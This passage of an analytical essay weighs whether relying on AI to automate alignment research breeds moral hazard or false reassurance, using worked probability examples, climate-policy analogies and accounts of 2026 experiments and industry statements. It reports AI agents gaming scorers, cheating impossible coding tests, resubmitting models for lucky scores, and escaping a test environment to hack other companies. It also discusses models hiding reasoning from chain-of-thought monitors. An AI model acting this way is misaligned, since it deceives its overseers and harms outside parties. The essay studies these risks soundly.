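Carlsmith is more optimistic because he sees much alignment research as normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects more trouble with conceptual research, where people can do little except think about the answer. Bowkis and colleagues would attribute much of science's good record to repeated correction. For example, physicists gave up the aether after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. In alignment, researchers could discover a mistake by releasing a misaligned system,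 so they may not get another chance. This reply is strong when the mistake concerns superhuman systems, but weaker when researchers can safely test the same idea on today's models.

AI agents would make some errors that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. Agents could also produce more papers than people have time to read carefully, or arguments that nobody can follow. If they invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

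Current models already make many mistakes. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They predict that reviewers will miss more of them in future, based on reasoning about how developers train agents. They did not measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written and human-written research.

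The last step is to combine the evidence into an overall estimate, and this can go wrong even if every paper is right. Human reviewers share biases, just as agents built from the same model do, and groups of papers may depend on the same assumption. Researchers who treat such papers as independent will count some evidence more than once.

### An example with ten papers

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that an agent is not scheming. Invented numbers can illustrate how much an assumption shared by all ten could matter.

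Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming. Ten papers each report a different test. An agent that isn't scheming always passes, while a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing any one test. The new agent passes all ten tests.

If the tests are independent, a scheming agent would pass all ten with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An honest agent would certainly pass them. Because the developer began with even odds, the probability that this agent is scheming is now

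(1/1,024) ÷ (1/1,024 + 1) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming agent passes every test. If it is right, a scheming agent passes each test with a probability of 4/9, independently of the others. Any single test is exactly as good as before, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5. But the probability that a scheming agent passes all ten is

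0.1 + 0.9 × (4/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1003,

and the probability that this agent is scheming is 0.1003 ÷ 1.1003, or about 9%. A developer who assumed that the tests were independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 90, although none of the papers contains an error.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the theory |
|---|---|---|
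| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% |
| 5 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9% |

The mistake hardly matters with one or two tests, but it grows with the amount of evidence, and automated research would make more evidence easy to produce. Another ninety papers would leave the true figure at about 9%, whereas one good test of the theory itself could change it substantially.

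A developer who knew about the shared theory could include it in the calculation. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety cases for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but some of these links will be unknown. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would simplify the calculation, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice.

### Reassurance from promises and from results

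A promise can reassure people before anyone has done the research, as when an official hears that AI will solve alignment and stops pushing for a law. Flawed results reassure people later, by seeming to show that a system is safe. Asking to see the evidence protects people well against an empty promise but poorly against flawed results, which may come with hundreds of papers.

Bowkis and colleagues write about flawed results. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* raises a similar fear that OpenAI will fix the faults it can see in its language models and "declare mission accomplished". *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research to AI may go well at first and make people complacent.

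Sound results could mislead people too. Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that company leaders and officials are unlikely to allow an AI to be released while a safety problem they understand remains unsolved, but may well overlook obscure problems. Solving the problems they understand could therefore remove their reason to wait, even though the obscure ones remain. This assumes that leaders would wait for those solutions, but competition might push them to release the AI anyway.

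The clearest case of someone doing less is Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He had concluded from results, rather than from a promise, that current methods would be enough, so his reassurance is false only if that conclusion is wrong.

The critics have much less evidence that the promise itself has made anyone less cautious. Lermen and MIRI explain why a developer might want to use it for that purpose, but they don't identify a legislator who dropped a bill, or a company that cut its safety budget, in the expectation that AI would solve alignment.

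## The case for relying on better future tools

It may be sensible to do less safety work now because better tools are coming, just as it can be sensible to postpone any job that will soon take much less effort. This reasoning supports leaving some alignment research to future AI, provided that the AI arrives in time and does the work well.

### Scarce people and plentiful AI labour

Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. In the first, people do all the research themselves. In the second, they start by building an alignment MVP, an AI that can do alignment research, and it helps with the rest. He argues that if the first route is possible, the second must be too. An aligned superintelligence could itself do alignment research, so building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who built one would also have much faster help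 with the remaining research.

If he is right, today's researchers can put off working out how to align a superintelligence. They need to align something about as capable as themselves and learn how to check its work. This nearer target also made Leike more optimistic. Carlsmith expects commercial incentives to help somewhat with the checking. AI companies want to automate many fields in which good work is hard to judge, so they have reason to invest in better ways of judging it. But he warns that this help could come too late if AI masters AI development well before it masters the other sciences.

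Carlsmith does not conclude that people can relax. Alignment is a young field with few examples of good research to train an AI on, and even an excellent research AI would achieve little if its developer didn't give it enough time or computing power. He wants developers to hold back capabilities work to make that time. He also mentions the opposite mistake of automating safety work too early, when the same effort would have achieved more after "another notch of capability improvement". He does not say how researchers should divide their effort today.

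Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, defends the plan in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026). She points out that people have often used a technology to deal with the problems it created. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police got cars too. Computers let people hack into systems, but they also let defenders watch for hackers automatically.

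Cotra thinks AI is a harder case because there may be little time. She guesses that a superintelligence nobody can control will arrive perhaps 12 months after AI research is automated. During that year, developers would have to move a great deal of AI labour from making AI smarter to making it safe and to defending against cyberattacks and pandemics. Before then, she would therefore concentrate on work that takes a long time however much labour is available. Her examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccine factories and public familiarity with ideas such as a US–China treaty to slow AI. Research that is mostly thinking and quick experiments can more easily be postponed.

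Cotra also sees several ways the plan could fail. No leading company has said what fraction of its AI labour it would redirect, and competition would push each of them to redirect very little. AI might become good at AI research while it is still bad at everything else, which would leave people with six months' warning and no useful help. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, she adds that people will slow the work down if they check everything the AI does, but will give it the power to take over if they stop checking. She hopes that companies will coordinate to go through each stage more slowly than they otherwise would. Relying on her version of the plan therefore also means relying on a slowdown that companies have not agreed to.

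Some people go further than Carlsmith or Cotra. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* says people sometimes claim that most useful safety work will happen at "crunch time" and that most work done now is marginal. The essay's author suspects that people who say this have run out of ideas, but admits that their reasoning has some logic.

### When early work is worth more

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord set out a general theory of when an hour of work does the most to prevent a catastrophe that could end humanity or ruin its future.

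Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making AI safer may find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that other researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that tools built later would have made it easier. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

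He gives four reasons for working early:

- **Course setting:** if an effort is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more.
- **Self-improvement:** people who learn a skill early can use it for longer.
- **Growth:** an hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** some work has to happen in sequence, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

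Ord suggests that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if people do it early. He would still do some specific research early, to learn whether a risk is credible and to attract academics to the subject. His theory is therefore a reason to change the mix of work over time, but not to do less in total.

Ord was writing when a survey of experts put even odds on roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Researchers can see a danger two years off much better than one thirty years off, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait. Serial depth also matters more. Ord was least sure of this factor, partly because the business examples he knew of had lead times of a couple of years at most. Lead times that short are a small part of three decades, but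 they could take up all the time left before March 2028. However, better tools are also closer, so a researcher who waits for them gives up less time.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, all else being equal, people should prefer earlier work because they don't know when they will face each risk. Research finished in 2027 may help against a disaster in 2029 or 2030, while research planned for 2030 would be too late for the earlier one. This counts against any plan that leaves the work to a short period just before the danger, since people may not recognise that period when it comes.

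### The dispute over delaying carbon cuts

Climate researchers had a similar argument in the 1990s. *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations* (Wigley, Richels and Edmonds, 1996) presented new paths for global emissions that took some account of how economies work. Emissions on these paths followed business as usual at first and fell more steeply later. Earlier paths from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, departed from business as usual immediately. Both sets of paths ended at the same concentrations of carbon dioxide.

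The IPCC's *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases* (1997), which Wigley and Richels helped to write, gives the arguments for and against delaying emissions cuts. In favour of delay, power stations and buildings last for decades, so replacing them as they wear out is cheaper than scrapping them early. Technology should also make each tonne of carbon cheaper to avoid in future. Economists discount future costs, so a given cut counts as cheaper if it happens later. For a target of 550 parts per million, a delayed path also lets the world emit 990 billion tonnes of carbon between 1991 and 2100, compared with 870 billion on the path that starts cutting at once.

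The case for early cuts is that limits on emissions give companies a reason to invent cleaner technology, and that countries that wait keep building things that burn carbon. If the safe concentration of carbon dioxide turns out to be lower than expected, those countries may have to scrap much of what they built. For example, keeping the concentration below 450 parts per million would require emissions to return to 1990 levels by about 2040, and two decades of delay would make that much harder.

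The studies that favoured delay assumed that technology would improve at the same rate whether or not governments limited emissions. This excluded one of the main benefits of acting early, which is that limits can speed up the improvement. The IPCC considered this effect important but could not say how large it was. The studies also looked for the cheapest way to reach a target and left out the damage that faster warming might do in the meantime.

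Even the delayed paths required action from the start. New equipment had to be cleaner than it would otherwise have been, research needed steady funding, and the studies assumed that everyone would immediately adopt any measure that paid for itself. A developer following the same logic could postpone some alignment research, but would already be funding what the later effort will need. The climate comparison is also limited, because a country can make up for some of its excess emissions by emitting less later, while a developer that releases a misaligned superintelligence may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

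### A worked example

A hypothetical example can show how sensible waiting differs from moral hazard. Suppose spending 10 units on safety now would cut the chance of a disaster from 5% to 3%. Researchers then promise a later fix that will eliminate the danger if it works and do nothing if it fails.

If the fix works, the earlier spending will have been unnecessary. The spending only helps if the fix fails, so its expected value is

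(1 − *p*) × 0.02 × *L*,

where *p* is the probability that the fix works and *L* is the loss in a disaster. With *p* at 0.6, spending now reduces the chance of disaster by 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 percentage points.

Society as a whole would lose 2,000 in a disaster. The spending is therefore worth 0.008 × 2,000 = 16 to society, which is more than the 10 it costs. Society should spend the money despite the promise.

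The developer would lose only 800. Before anyone promised a fix, the spending was worth 0.02 × 800 = 16 to the developer, so the developer would have paid for it. With the promise, the spending is worth only 0.008 × 800 = 6.4, so the developer keeps its money. This is moral hazard because the developer has judged the odds correctly but, with other people bearing most of the risk, cuts back further than society's losses would justify.

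Now suppose the fix works with probability 0.9. The spending is then worth only 0.002 × 2,000 = 4 to society, so society should wait too, which makes this a case of rational reliance.

If society believes that the probability is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, it will still wait, which is a mistake because waiting saves 10 but gives up protection worth 16. This is false reassurance, and it can happen without a conflict of interest.

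| Who decides | Loss in a disaster | Chance the fix works | Value of spending 10 now | Decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 2,000 | No fix promised | 40 | Spend | |
| Society | 2,000 | 60% | 16 | Spend | |
| Society | 2,000 | 90% | 4 | Wait | Rational reliance |
| Society | 2,000 | Believed 90%, really 60% | Seems 4, really 16 | Wait | False reassurance |
| Developer | 800 | No fix promised | 16 | Spend | |
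| Developer | 800 | 60% | 6.4 | Wait | Moral hazard |

Society should wait only if the fix has more than a 75% chance of working, but the developer will wait whenever that chance is above 37.5%. Between those two figures, waiting is bad for society, even if the developer knows the odds exactly. At 60%, liability would change the developer's decision to wait if it raised the developer's loss in a disaster above 1,250.

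The example assumes that the fix arrives before the danger and that the developer spends either the full amount or nothing, although a real developer could cut its spending by half. It also assumes that society cares only about average losses, whereas people who especially want to avoid a catastrophe would keep spending even if the fix were more likely to work. The developer gains only the 10 it saves by waiting, although in practice it might also release its product sooner. Finally, the example assumes that spending now has no effect on whether the fix works, much as the climate studies assumed that early limits would not speed up invention.

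The example also assumes that the fix is equally likely to work whether the problem is easy or hard. Suppose instead there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, the fix fails, just as extra workers are no use against bedrock in Lermen's excavation, and the chance of disaster is 12.5%, which spending now would cut to 7.5%. If alignment is easy, the fix works, but there was never any danger. On average, spending still cuts the risk from 5% to 3%, and the fix still works with probability 0.6, but only when it isn't needed. The spending therefore keeps its full value of 40 to society and 16 to the developer, so both should pay.

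### Using a weak model to teach a strong one

Whether it is rational to rely on future tools depends on how likely AI is to be able to do alignment research. Two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026 give some of the best evidence so far.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described in April an experiment that gave AI agents an open problem in alignment. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, and the experiment imitated that situation by having a small model teach a larger one. The small model was poor at judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents had to find a way to train the larger model on these unreliable judgements so that it did nearly as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

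The team measured success as the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the larger model would be right 80% of the time if it were trained on correct answers. A method that gets the larger model to 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The agents wrote and ran their own experiments and shared results on a forum. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

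The contest was uneven because the two researchers were adjusting old methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect let them practice on the final test. They found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to change a single answer and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. On a separate coding task, where the larger model was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, the agents ran the programs instead.

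Wen and colleagues also tested the agents' methods on mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, but another worked only on mathematics. When the team applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they did not apply it well. The 97% result is strong evidence that agents can find a method that suits particular models and data, but weaker evidence that a developer could use the methods they find.

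### The August study of ten faults

Chen and colleagues designed their August study partly to test whether the agents' fixes would work more widely. Five agents at a time spent up to 48 hours trying to reduce one fault in a small model. The researchers measured each fault on three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was how much of the gap to a perfect result the agents had closed, so raising a model from 40 to 70 out of 100 would score 50%.

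The team combined these scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result than an ordinary average when the scores are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps gets 32%, while the ordinary average is 55%. A method that achieves nothing on one benchmark gets zero overall. This made it hard for the agents to succeed by fixing only the easiest part of a fault.

The agents never saw the test questions, and the team withheld one further benchmark for each fault. It also disqualified methods that significantly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The leading methods improved results on the withheld benchmark for all ten faults, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks make the August result stronger evidence of real fixes than the April result.

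The comparison with people is less informative. The 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, AI searches for promising methods, and people refine what it finds.

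The costs do support the claim that AI labour could become plentiful. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150. Starting from a researcher's idea did not improve the agents' results. But in April, agents had done much better when people gave each one a different direction to explore, so it is unclear how much guidance they still need.

In a smaller trial, Chen and colleagues tested something closer to the plan of having each AI align its successor. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples. However, it was working to raise the early version's score on this kind of audit,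 and that version had already received some alignment training.

The team found cheating in only 39 of the main study's 1,601 attempts, and none of these produced a method that the team reported as a success. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring.

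### Research that has no score

Both experiments gave the agents a score to raise. No benchmark exists for a fault that nobody has noticed, and some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues trained each model for half an hour and could try hundreds of ideas, but experiments on these slower faults would take much longer. They think alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not test whether their fixes would last through heavy further training on other tasks.

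Cotton-Barratt's three types of alignment work help show which research can wait. He expects AI to take over running experiments first, because this requires nearly the same skills as capabilities research, so he sees little need to speed up that automation. A researcher whose experiment would take months of engineering has a good reason to wait.

Conceptual research, such as deciding what to aim for, is harder to automate because it lacks a clear signal of progress, a difficulty Bowkis and colleagues describe in fuzzy tasks. It also becomes more valuable as experiments become easier to run, since thousands of agents need something worth measuring. Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, so in the August study people had done an important part of the research before the agents began.

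AI could also work directly on aligning a particular system, for example by inspecting its training data or monitoring the system during training. Cotton-Barratt compares this work to engineering and the experiments to science. He thinks developers might succeed at it without being able to measure their success. In that case, a system trained to score as well as possible on the best available measure could end up less aligned than one trained according to the developers' best guess.

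The probability that AI will "solve alignment" therefore combines the odds for different parts of the problem. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of fixing every fault that people can measure, and a two-thirds chance of handling the conceptual work as well. If both are necessary, the chance of a complete fix is 0.9 × 2/3, or 60%. Someone who saw the August results and applied the 90% to the whole problem would make the same mistake as the society in the worked example, which waited when it should have spent.

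## The case that automated alignment makes safety work more urgent

The worked example assumed that spending on safety now does not help the later fix. That makes the two substitutes, so the more likely the fix is, the less the spending is worth. But an automated alignment researcher may need a lot of preparation. If it does, the two are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, and a developer who believes in the fix has more reason to spend now.

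### What preparation is worth

Suppose the developer spends its 10 units on preparing for the fix instead of on a direct safeguard, and this raises the fix's chance of working from 0.6 to 0.9. Disaster can happen only if the fix fails, and its chance is then 5%. The overall risk falls from 0.4 × 5%, or 2%, to 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%. This reduction of 1.5 percentage points is worth 0.015 × 2,000 = 30 to society and 0.015 × 800 = 12 to the developer.

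The same developer would pay 10 for the preparation, though it refused to pay 10 for the direct safeguard, which was worth only 6.4 to it once someone had promised a fix. If nobody expected a fix, the preparation would be worthless because there would be nothing to prepare for.

Moral hazard can still occur, depending largely on how much present work can improve the odds. If the preparation raised the chance only to 0.8, it would be worth 20 to society but 8 to the developer, so the developer wouldn't pay for it. The developer pays only for preparation that adds more than 25 percentage points, while society would want any that adds more than 10.

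Safety work done now could greatly improve the odds of alignment if the first AI systems to do research pass their faults on to their successors. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warn that today's models are occasionally misaligned, and that this could get worse with each generation that AI builds, until people lose control. To take an invented example, if each system has a 95% chance of producing an aligned successor, ten handovers in a row succeed about 60% of the time. With a 99% chance at each handover, that rises to about 90%. This assumes that no later system repairs an earlier one's faults, though a good one might.

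No one yet has a dependable way to make even the first system trustworthy. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the two main kinds of alignment training. One rewards a model for following written principles, but this behavior may not carry over to situations outside the training. The other uses training data to give the model a generally aligned character. Heavy training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model learns to adapt its aligned-seeming thoughts to suit the goal.

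Checking the AI's work is also getting harder. OpenAI relies mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out. He thinks researchers may be able to solve these problems, but the work has to come before anyone hands alignment research to a system they can't monitor.

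Reviewers are also scarce. Favaro and Clark write that human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude took over writing code, and by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. AI can do some of the reviewing. When Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on old code, it found the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. That is useful, but a mistaken inference about whether a model is scheming is much harder to recognise than a bug in a website.

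The time for using AI researchers may be short as well. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, expects fully automated AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence if it sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. If people took two years to develop methods for checking AI systems, those methods would arrive long after the systems that needed them. Cotra's advice to start slow preparations early follows from the same worry.

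Better AI tools can also make extra time more valuable. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a commenter named Nick who used to think slowing down was pointless, since a year's pause at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have changed nothing. Then he saw how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and he now thinks another six months might decide the outcome. This is a good argument for delay just before the danger, when the tools are at their best, but it gives little support for delay in general.

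### Believers who want to slow down

Several people who expect AI to do alignment research have called for more caution. Pachocki, whose company is trying to build an automated AI researcher, doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models apply their training to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. Yet he writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce.

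Favaro and Clark are less sure what automated research would do for alignment. They think future models might find solutions that people haven't, or be wise enough to stop development if they can't find any. They also think people might be unable to tell whether alignment is getting better or worse. They want the world to be able to slow or pause development, partly so that alignment research can keep up. Fortune (2026) overstated their position when it reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", since they did not call for a pause now.

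Paul Christiano relies heavily on automated alignment in his hopes for controlling superintelligence, but he also wants developers to pause algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how they build and train AI. He once led alignment work at OpenAI, later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. He gave his view that November, speaking as a private citizen, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. According to Patel's summary, he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to work out the solution during the intelligence explosion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that developers should stop algorithmic progress "right now".

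His reason is security. A developer that uses AIs as researchers may find them going wrong and want to slow down. If a rival can steal its research secrets or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), slowing down gives that rival the lead. Patel summarises his proposal as a pause until the labs can protect both. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a longer pause, lasting until alignment is ready too. Either way, security is clearly a complement. It does nothing to align a model, but without it a developer may not be able to take the time that alignment needs.

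Christiano's estimates of the danger rose during the autumn. In September he put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November he told Patel that the one-year risk of a takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that superintelligence had perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed down. He warned in September that such figures are expressions of his beliefs rather than the output of a precise model, so the increase is better evidence of his growing alarm than of a change in the risk.

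### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

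A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By early August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. Senior people were much more likely to sign, and those who did included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

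The signatories also included many of the people behind the plans for automated alignment. Leike and Sutskever, who had announced OpenAI's four-year goal together in 2023, both signed, as did Carlsmith and Shah. Their plans have hardly led them to think that the problem is solved.

But neither the statement they signed nor any of the 70 comments from signatories mentions using AI to solve alignment. The statement's reasons for buying time are to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. A few signatories do connect it to alignment research. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google working on how to supervise advanced AI, wrote that oversight is a tractable problem but needs more research and time. His colleague Xerxes Dotiwalla wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Both comments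 fit the view that people must prepare before they hand research over to AI. But a signatory could want the option to slow down for many other reasons, including cyberattacks, job losses and concentration of power.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was too soft. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he objects that phrases such as "security measures" leave readers feeling that ordinary techniques can handle the problem, when he considers those techniques useless against self-improving superintelligence. If he is right, even a warning can give false reassurance. Mowshowitz agrees that the statement plays down the danger, but defends its vagueness because more explicit wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

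### Urgency to build the researcher

A company that takes automated alignment seriously may hurry both to prepare for it and to build it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but has not made this a priority "because of the urgency we feel about RSI and automated alignment research". RSI is recursive self-improvement, which he fears could outpace safety. He gives both the danger and the hoped-for remedy as reasons for the same choice of research.

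Alignment work is hard to separate from capabilities work in practice. Pachocki points out that the industry's progress on alignment has mostly come along with progress in capabilities, as when better reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. Leike admitted in 2022 that an AI built for alignment research might speed up ordinary AI research even more. In the numerical example, preparation helped because it changed only the fix's chance of working. Suppose that rushing to build the AI researcher also raises that chance from 0.6 to 0.9, but increases the chance of disaster if the fix fails from 5% to 20%. The risk is then 0.1 × 20%, or 2%, the same as the original 0.4 × 5%.

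Complementarity therefore supports urgency about only some kinds of work. Better monitoring, tighter security and more people able to judge research all make an AI researcher safer to use without making it arrive much sooner, whereas a faster training method mainly makes it arrive sooner. Pachocki does not claim that greatly accelerating AI research is the right thing for the research community to do. He says OpenAI concentrates on self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. That is a competitive reason, and it would apply even if AI were useless for alignment. Fortune reported that his essay appeared alongside OpenAI figures showing that its researchers had run more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

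### The price of asking everyone to slow down

Favaro and Clark write that if a slowdown could be verified, they would expect Anthropic to slow or pause, provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. This requires little of Anthropic unless the others agree. Favaro and Clark think agreement would be hard, because developers can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos, and the parties would have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. One company could pause alone immediately, they write, but this "accomplishes much less", because it would mostly change which company leads.

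The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" give the same answer. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop alone, so everyone has to coordinate. His colleague Jason Wolfe wrote that competition rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, fears that competition will leave less and less room for error. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

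The worked example can show this too if it has two developers, each of which would lose 800 in a disaster. Slowing down loses a developer 10, but it gives people more time to prepare and raises the fix's chance of working by 15 percentage points. If both slow down, the chance rises from 0.6 to 0.9, as before. Each developer's slowdown is worth 0.15 × 0.05 × 800 = 6 to itself and 6 to its rival.

| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps going |
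|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows down** | Gains 2 | Loses 4 |
| **Developer keeps going** | Gains 6 | Gains nothing |

In a simple example with two developers, a developer that slows down loses 10, and the preparation this allows is worth 6 to each of them. Each developer does better by 4 if it keeps going, whatever the other does, so neither slows down, even though both would gain 2 if both did. A single developer that controlled the whole outcome would slow down, because it would get the full benefit of 12. In reality, slowing down alone could be worse than in this example, because a less careful rival might build the first automated researcher.

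The reply about competition is therefore good but incomplete. A person can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still work for a company that is racing. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer, explains why he signed the statement in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He rejects the suggestion of ulterior motives and says that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. But employees' sincerity doesn't show what their employers will do. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, so the companies helped decide how much they would be asked to do.

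Companies can take some useful steps without anyone else's agreement. Christiano wrote in September that developers have "a lot of power to unilaterally improve the situation", by strengthening safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risks. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement but said he would also like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Wolfe wants companies to be more open about training and how they use models internally. Taking such steps is a better test of a company's concern than promising to slow down with everyone else. OpenAI paused some of its training after a security breach that it disclosed in July, which at least shows that a company can stop for a while without an international agreement.

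### Where the alarm came from

If the plan for automated alignment makes people more cautious, it should be one of the things that alarmed them, but the order of events points mostly to other causes. Axios traces the alarm to April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic's warning about self-improvement followed in June. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later.

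Nolan, a Fortune reporter, thinks this last incident sparked much of the alarm. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), she also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said they "don't want a pause". Walker Smith, a signatory at Meta, called the breach a clear warning that people need time to work on alignment. In September, the sponsors of several state AI laws similarly described recent reports of AI agents cheating and hacking as a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

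The breach can't explain every warning, since Favaro and Clark published theirs seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed it. They based their warning on how much of Anthropic's own work Claude was doing. Christiano cites both the speed of recent progress and incidents suggesting that current training can teach agents to undermine human control. Neither he nor Pachocki says that the plan to use AI for alignment made him more worried.

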